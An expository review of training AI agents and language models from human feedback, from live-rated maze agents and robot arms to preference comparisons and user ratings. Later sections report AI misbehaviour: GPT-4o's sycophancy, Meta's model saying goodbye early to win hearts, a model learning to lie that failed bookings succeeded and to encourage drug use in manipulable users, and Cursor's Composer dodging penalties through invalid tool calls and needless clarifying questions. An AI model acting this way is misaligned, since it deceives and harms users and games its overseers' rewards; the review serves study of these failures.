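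Voting did better than both GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE Individual for every group of trainers Ji and Chen considered. In the two mazes it also beat the hand-written reward, which GUIDE had not done. However, each GUIDE agent learned from one person's ten minutes of ratings, whereas Voting used ratings from 50 people, more than eight hours' worth in each maze. A fairer comparison is with a single model trained on everyone's ratings. Voting beat that model in the mazes, but the pooled model did well at bowling. So how the ratings are combined matters, though much of Voting's advantage over GUIDE could come from having more data. Voting also makes sense only if the trainers want the same thing, as they did here but Cobot's users did not.

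### Physical robots in 2026

In several recent systems for robot arms, an operator takes control when the arm goes wrong and confirms at the end of an attempt whether it succeeded, rather than rating every move. *USER* (2026) used sparse human rewards of this kind to teach an arm to tighten caps and move objects. Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, calls even this level of supervision a "human bottleneck", because fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long people can supervise a robot.

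Researchers have therefore also tried to have a model make the final judgement of success. *USER* reports that a learned reward model did about as well as human rewards when an arm had to insert a peg. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) replaced the operator's key press with a vision-language model, a network that relates images to text, after showing the system three videos of each task done correctly. The arm learned to close a drawer, pick up an apple and stack cubes, and people had to step in less and less often. With a rival reward model that couldn't reliably tell near-successes from real ones, the success rate didn't improve reliably and people had to keep intervening.

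A model that judges images can also go wrong when the scene changes. *EvoHIL* (2026) notes that different lighting can make a fixed model mislabel attempts at the same task, and that more training on old recordings won't help. It instead uses the operator's confirmations to keep updating the model during training, and tests this on six tasks with two kinds of robot. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real-Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2026) similarly adjusts a general-purpose vision-language reward model using occasional human interventions. Across six tasks, this required 28 percent less human effort than the comparison methods, and performance dropped about half as much when conditions changed.

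GUIDE's model learns to judge behaviour entirely from a trainer's feedback, whereas these models can already judge many tasks and need a person mainly to correct them. *Large Reward Models* (2026) replaces the person with a vision-language model that scores each frame. This improved robots that had first learned by imitation, but in simulation it did not match a reward that used information hidden from the camera.

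### Tasks without a task reward, and harder tasks

It is an open question whether a person's live ratings alone can teach an agent a difficult task from images. Of Deep TAMER, GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE, only Deep TAMER learned without a task reward. The original version succeeded at bowling, but the updated one did much worse than GUIDE in the mazes. On a real robot arm, *OHP-RL* succeeded in 34 percent of attempts when it learned from human interventions without also maximising the task reward. Recent work on learned human reward, such as *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still adds that reward to a task reward.

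The tasks were also short. GUIDE's mazes lasted at most 15 seconds, so a trainer saw at least 40 attempts in ten minutes and never had to judge a move whose consequences were minutes away. Robots can now do longer tasks, but they are trained differently. *ARM* (2026) reports a 99.4 percent success rate at folding towels, using labels for relative progress because absolute scores were inconsistent and expensive. Pref-GUIDE also relies on relative judgements, but ARM's robot learned by imitating recorded behaviour, with more weight on the better parts, rather than from live human ratings.

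GUIDE's participants were new to the tasks, but anyone can see whether an agent is exploring a maze or getting closer to a treasure. Deep TAMER's trainers had played the game and practised giving feedback before they started. None of these experiments had people train an agent on a task they couldn't already judge by watching, such as a game with unfamiliar rules or a repair that only a specialist could assess.

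## Comparisons and user ratings in language models

A live trainer has to watch an agent for as long as it learns. GUIDE's participants did this for ten minutes, but many reinforcement-learning systems practise for hundreds or thousands of hours. Paul Christiano and colleagues thought training such systems with direct human reward would take far too much of people's time. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, they instead had people judge recordings of less than 1 percent of the agent's behaviour. A reward model learned from those judgements and supplied the reward for the rest.

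### Choosing between two clips

In this method, three processes run at the same time. The agent tries to maximise the reward predicted by a reward model. A program shows a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. For each pair, the person picks the better clip, calls them equal or says that they can't be compared, which took three to five seconds on average. The reward model learns from all the comparisons so far.

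The model adds up its predicted rewards for the steps in each clip, and the clip with the higher total should usually win. Pref-GUIDE later used nearly the same formula, but Christiano and colleagues also allowed for slips by assuming that 10 percent of answers are random. If the clips' totals are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the probability that the person picks the first is

$$P = 0.9 \times \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} + 0.05$$

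The predicted chance that a person will choose either clip never exceeds 95 percent, however far apart the clips' totals are. A careless click therefore does less damage, because it can't contradict a prediction made with complete certainty.

Simulated robots learned to move nearly as well as robots trained on the programmed reward after people made 700 comparisons, which took about an hour. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, although nobody had a formula for a good backflip. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In a driving game, people favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than one that learned from the score. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human judges comes from a single run.

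Comparisons remove the problem of reaction time. Both clips have finished before the person answers, so a slow answer still refers to the right behaviour. The model has to infer which moments in a clip made the difference, but it can do so from many comparisons without estimating the person's delay. Comparisons also avoid the drifting scale that Pref-GUIDE was designed to correct.

Christiano and colleagues report that people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. However, their experiment testing the two methods used a program as the judge. In the robot tasks, a model that learned from the program's comparisons did much better than one that learned from its exact scores. Human inconsistency can't explain that result, and the researchers suggest that widely varying scores were harder to predict. In the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

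The method doesn't allow immediate correction. A key press can change a TAMER agent's next move, whereas a comparison affects the agent only after the reward model has learned from it and the agent has practised some more. The person never sees the agent respond, so they can't lead it through a task step by step as COACH's trainer did with the pink ball. A comparison doesn't depend on how well the agent has been doing, so it is more consistent than the feedback people gave MacGlashan's virtual dogs, but the better of two clips may still be bad.

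People still have to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model had no data on the behaviour the agent developed later. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

### From clips to replies

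Developers of language models adapted this method to text. Paid annotators use written guidelines to choose between replies, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely.

Companies can also collect ratings, such as a thumbs-up, from people who use the finished product, at almost no cost. These ratings are more like live reward in that a person approves or disapproves of one reply while using the system. But ratings collected for later training aren't real-time reward, because they don't change the model the user is talking to. The company pools them with other people's ratings and trains a later version, so users can't see what their own ratings taught the model and adjust their teaching the way Sophie's trainers did.

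### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The update also included fresher data and changes to the use of memory, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI believes that the combined changes left its main reward signal with less influence, and that this signal had previously kept the model from becoming too sycophantic. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.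 An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account reports a test in which OpenAI removed only the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much of the increase in sycophancy that data caused.

Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tested it on a small number of users, and thumbs ratings were among the measures it normally checks in such trials. These users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy yet and released the update. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a trial that relies on those ratings will also favour a flattering model.

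### Training on hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the company's chatbot would get a heart, a reaction that users can add to replies. To isolate the effect of these reactions, they trained three versions of a language model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

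| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model with the highest weight learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes several times in a row while the user was still typing. Han and colleagues write that training on hearts maintained helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16 percent drop in the score.

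Only about one reply in 1,000 got a heart, whereas about one in 20 of Cobot's actions got some feedback. The researchers labelled all replies without a heart 0, although most satisfied users presumably didn't react. Correct refusals to help with something dangerous also rarely get hearts, and the reward model sometimes penalised them. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

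Users also gave hearts more often in certain kinds of conversation, such as companionship and personal writing. Unlike Cobot, Meta's model had one policy for everyone, and its tone became more cheerful overall.

### Learning which users to manipulate

A model can get better ratings by giving better replies, but also by deceiving or influencing the person who rates it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate the users. In each round, the model under test talked with these users about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics, and was then trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

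In the first experiments, every simulated user could be won over by harmful replies, and the model learned to give such replies within a few rounds. In the booking task, for example, the tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. They gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only some of the users in the therapy-like conversations manipulable. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. The other users seemed independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were manipulable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while advising the rest properly. It did so even when the descriptions didn't state that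 the users were gullible.

A simple calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 2% of users are manipulable, and a harmful reply earns +1 from them and −1 from anyone else, while sound advice earns the opposite. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.96. Giving harmful replies to manipulable users and sound advice to everyone else raises the average only to 1, but it raises the reward in conversations with manipulable users from −1 to +1. If the model can recognise those conversations, it can change its behaviour there without losing reward elsewhere. A smaller group provides fewer examples to learn from, but the incentive in each conversation is the same.

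Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first, mixing in standard safety-training data, had little effect on the harmful behaviour even when that data made up 75 percent of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Those benchmarks were a poor guide to the harmful behaviour. A model that targeted 2 percent of users with harmful replies scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, probably because the test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered those replies.

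The second remedy was to have another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather at their destination. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter removed much of the harmful behaviour, but the model could still learn it from borderline cases that got through.

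The researchers decided how the simulated users would rate harmful replies, so the study can't show how many real people would reward manipulation. It does show that ordinary training can produce a model that finds and exploits such people if they exist. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the model didn't need to plan far ahead. Myopic learning, which protects against positive circuits, would therefore not prevent this problem. Paid annotators are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. It can still exploit weaknesses that annotators share.

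### Retraining every few hours

Some companies now retrain their models so often that the process is closer to live training. Cursor makes a code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company learns from these decisions. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability $p$ of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

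$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25 percent. The policy-gradient update has the same form as COACH's basic update, with this reward in place of the trainer's feedback. It requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version, collects people's responses to it and trains again. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

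The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. Accepted and ignored suggestions have advantages over hearts as a signal. People accept or ignore suggestions as part of their work, so almost every suggestion gets a response. Ignoring one is also fairly clear, so Cursor can reasonably count it as a rejection.

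In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its coding agent, which carries out larger tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a trial with users, Composer's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied messages. Despite the name "real-time RL", each cycle pools billions of tokens (pieces of text) from many users, because the signal is too noisy to learn from in small amounts.

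Composer also found ways to avoid bad ratings. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail a task, because it then received no penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid requests as failures and the second by changing the reward.

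Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks soon fail when real people are trying to get work done. This is true only if the reward reflects what those people want. Cursor discovered Composer's excessive questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, so the ratings alone had not corrected the problem.

### When approval is a poor guide

People can also approve of replies that don't serve them well. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. Participants in one read about an invented conflict, and those in the other discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both, people rated sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality than replies that didn't simply take their side. The sycophantic replies also made them more convinced that they were right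 and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 28 percent in the invented conflicts and 10 percent in the real ones. For the real conflicts, the researchers had only one side of the story, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that might distort someone's beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average when people had sent messages written by Claude and regretted it. But they were above average when people had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and most of these people showed no sign of realising that anything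 was wrong. Approval seems to be a better guide once people know how things turned out.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested this more directly with small language models that worked on tasks by day and retrained each night. A separate model, the judge, used the simulated user's reaction to decide whether an attempt was worth learning from, and ignored silence and vague replies. In a shopping task, users knew whether they had got the right product. For two weeks, four of five models trained with the best version of the judge performed nearly as well as models trained on the true outcomes, but they later declined. In a customer-service task, users couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80 percent of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the user had thanked the agent.

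Interpreting customers' reactions more accurately can't fix this, because the customers don't have the missing information. Live trainers have the same limitation, but most experiments with them used tasks with results that were easy to see, such as whether a robot had reached the water.

Other recent systems learn from reactions that contain more information than a rating. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that learns from people's follow-up messages. It compares the model's original reply with what the model would have written if it had already seen the follow-up, so it can learn from a complaint what to change. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) had 30 people each do 20 writing or design tasks with an agent. For 20 of these people, the agent adapted after every task, using their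 messages, their direct edits and the criteria they had set. The success rate of its first drafts rose by 4.5 to 20.9 percent. Like Cobot with its most dedicated users, the agent learned one person's preferences from that person alone, but the messages, edits and criteria gave it far more information than Cobot got from hugs and spanks.
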